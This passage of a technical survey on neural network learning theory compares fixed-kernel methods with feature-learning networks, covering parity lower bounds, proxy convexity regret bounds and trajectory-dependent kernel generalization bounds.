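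These combinations form a space of dimension at most n. The squared lengths of the N targets' projections onto that space therefore add up to at most n. Ignoring the initial output, which adds at most one dimension, the mean squared error averaged over the targets is at least

1 − n/N.

The 2-sparse parities from the discussion of Telgarsky's theorem are products of two of d random input signs. For d = 100 there are 4,950 such products, and they are uncorrelated. With 1,000 examples, any fixed-kernel method has an average error of at least 0.80, while always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. A learner that can adapt to the labels only has to identify one of the 4,950 pairs, which takes about 12 bits.

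Wei and colleagues proved that, on noisy 2-XOR, tangent-kernel classifiers need at least order d² examples, while a two-layer ReLU network trained with a penalty on the size of its weights needs only order d. The difference comes from the margins. Four neurons are enough to compute |x₁| − |x₂|, which has the correct sign on every input, and this small network has a margin of order 1/√d, compared with 1/d for fixed tangent features. The required sample grows like one over the squared margin, so at d = 100 the trained network needs order 100 examples and the tangent-kernel classifier needs order 10,000.

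Their result for the network applies to the weights that minimise the penalised loss. They prove that a noisy form of gradient descent finds such weights in a reasonable number of steps, but only for an infinitely wide network. The separation therefore shows what a network can gain by adapting its features, but it doesn't show that ordinary SGD always achieves that gain.

The single ReLU neuron of Yehudai and Shamir is a more extreme case. Summing neurons with the same direction and different biases can produce a rapidly oscillating wave. In d dimensions there are exponentially many such waves, in different directions and almost uncorrelated with each other. If a modest number of fixed features could approximate every such neuron with modest coefficients, they could also approximate all these waves, which is impossible for essentially the same reason as in the calculation above.

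In *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019), Allen-Zhu and Li found a gap between networks and kernel methods that depends on depth. Their targets have the form F(x) + αG(F(x)), where α is small and F and G are fairly simple functions. Learning only F leaves a squared error of order α². They prove that SGD on a three-layer residual network can reduce the error to nearly α⁴, while for some of these targets no kernel method with the same number of examples gets below order α². With α = 0.1 and constants set to one, these errors are about 0.0001 and 0.01. The network can learn F in one layer and then learn G as a function of F(x), whereas a kernel method has to learn the much more complicated function G(F(x)) directly from x.

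### Where fixed features are enough

These separations do not contradict the theorems of Cao and Gu or Ji and Telgarsky, which give sufficient conditions for learning. On noisy 2-XOR, order d² examples are enough for a wide near-linear network, but a narrower or differently scaled network may need fewer.

The advantage of adapting also depends on the target. All the examples above have a hidden simple structure, such as dependence on two coordinates or a function built in two stages. If the target is a sum of all 4,950 products with independent Gaussian coefficients, scaled to mean square 1, no method can achieve an average squared error below 1 − n/N, because n examples determine at most n combinations of the coefficients. On such targets a near-linear network loses little by not adapting.

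Fixed features can also work well in practice. The kernel beat several of the shallower networks that Arora and colleagues trained, and Malladi and colleagues cite results in which tangent kernels did well on datasets of a few hundred examples.

### Regret bounds without near-linearity

The regret argument can also work for networks that move far from their starting weights. In *Proxy Convexity* (2021), Frei and Gu replace the tangent-line inequality with a weaker one. A loss ℓₜ is proxy convex if there are functions gₜ and hₜ such that, for all weight vectors w and u,

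⟨∇ℓₜ(w), w − u⟩ ≥ gₜ(w) − hₜ(u).

Ordinary convexity is the case in which both functions equal ℓₜ. The regret proof uses convexity only to bound this inner product, so the same steps give

(1/n) Σₜ gₜ(wₜ) ≤ (1/n) Σₜ hₜ(u) + D²/(2ηn) + ηG²/2.

Here gₜ can be any quantity we want to make small, such as a bound on the error count, and hₜ can be the loss of a simpler model. Frei and Gu show that many existing guarantees for neural networks follow from this inequality or from a related condition on the size of the gradient.

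A two-layer network with leaky ReLU shows how this removes the width requirement. Leaky ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and a smaller slope α > 0 for negative ones. Ji and Telgarsky's homogeneity identity, and the regret bound they derive from it, still hold. Suppose a unit vector β satisfies y β·x ≥ γ₀ on every example, and let the comparator W̄ give neuron s the weight vector λaₛβ/√m. For any weights W,

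y⟨∇f(W, x), W̄⟩ = (λ/m) Σₛ σ′(wₛ·x) · y β·x ≥ λαγ₀.

The comparator does well whatever the network's current features are, so they don't need to stay close to their initial values. With α = 0.5, γ₀ = 0.1 and λ = 92, the comparator's loss is at most 0.01 on every example. If the weights start close to zero, with η = 1 and n = 1,000,000, the average running loss at every width is at most 92²/n + 0.02, or about 0.028.

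The drawback is a weaker comparator. A linear classifier could separate these examples, so the bound does not show that the network learns anything a linear classifier could not. For ordinary ReLU, α is zero and the lower bound disappears, because all the neurons might be inactive on some input.

### Kernels that follow the training path

Another approach keeps the kernel but lets it change with the network. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. (Yilan Chen, the first author, did not lead either of the earlier papers by groups under that name.) At time t, the loss on any example z changes at the rate

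−(1/n) Σᵢ ⟨∇ℓ(wₜ; z), ∇ℓ(wₜ; zᵢ)⟩,

where zᵢ is the i-th training example. Integrating from 0 to T gives

ℓ(w_T; z) = ℓ(w₀; z) − (1/n) Σᵢ K(z, zᵢ),

where K(z, z′) is the integral of ⟨∇ℓ(wₜ; z), ∇ℓ(wₜ; z′)⟩ over the training time. This identity is exact for any differentiable network, wide or narrow. The final loss is always a kernel predictor, but its kernel depends on the whole training path.

The usual Rademacher bound for kernels requires a kernel chosen before seeing the data. Chen and colleagues deal with this through stability: replacing one training example changes the path only slightly, so different training sets produce similar kernels. The main term of their bound on the gap between risk and training loss is

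Γ = 2 √(A(L₀ − L_T)/n),

where L₀ and L_T are the training losses at the start and end. A is the integral of the squared gradient norm over the training time, averaged over the examples. If the loss falls by 0.7, A = 100 and n = 10,000, then Γ is about 0.17. Labels that are hard to fit keep the gradients large for longer, which raises A.

In the experiments, Γ follows the measured gap for a two-layer network on 4,000 images of cats and dogs and for ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10. Γ also rises with the share of random labels. For the two-layer network, an older bound based on the norms of the trained weights exceeds 12,000.

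The full guarantee is much weaker than these plots suggest. For long runs on a non-convex loss, it has another term of order √(T/n), and the mini-batch version has one of order T/√n, up to logarithms. For CIFAR-10, √n is about 224, so ignoring constants, this last term exceeds 1 once T passes 224. The theorem also assumes that the loss is smooth in the weights, which excludes ReLU networks. Γ depends on the actual training path, so it cannot predict the result of training in advance.

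Chen and colleagues use their bound to show a benefit from learning features. The target is a degree-p polynomial in the input's component along a single unknown direction in d dimensions. Kernel methods need order d^p examples. For a two-layer network that first learns the direction, Γ becomes small once n exceeds order d^(s/2+2), where s ≤ p is the lowest degree with a non-zero coefficient in the polynomial's Hermite expansion.

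This covers only the gap between training loss and risk. The combined argument also relies on a training result by Bietti and co-authors, which needs more than order d^(s+2) examples when the penalty on the output weights is small enough for Γ to vanish. It therefore improves on kernels only when p is greater than s + 2. For s = 2 and p = 8, it needs slightly more than d⁴ examples, compared with d⁸ for kernels.
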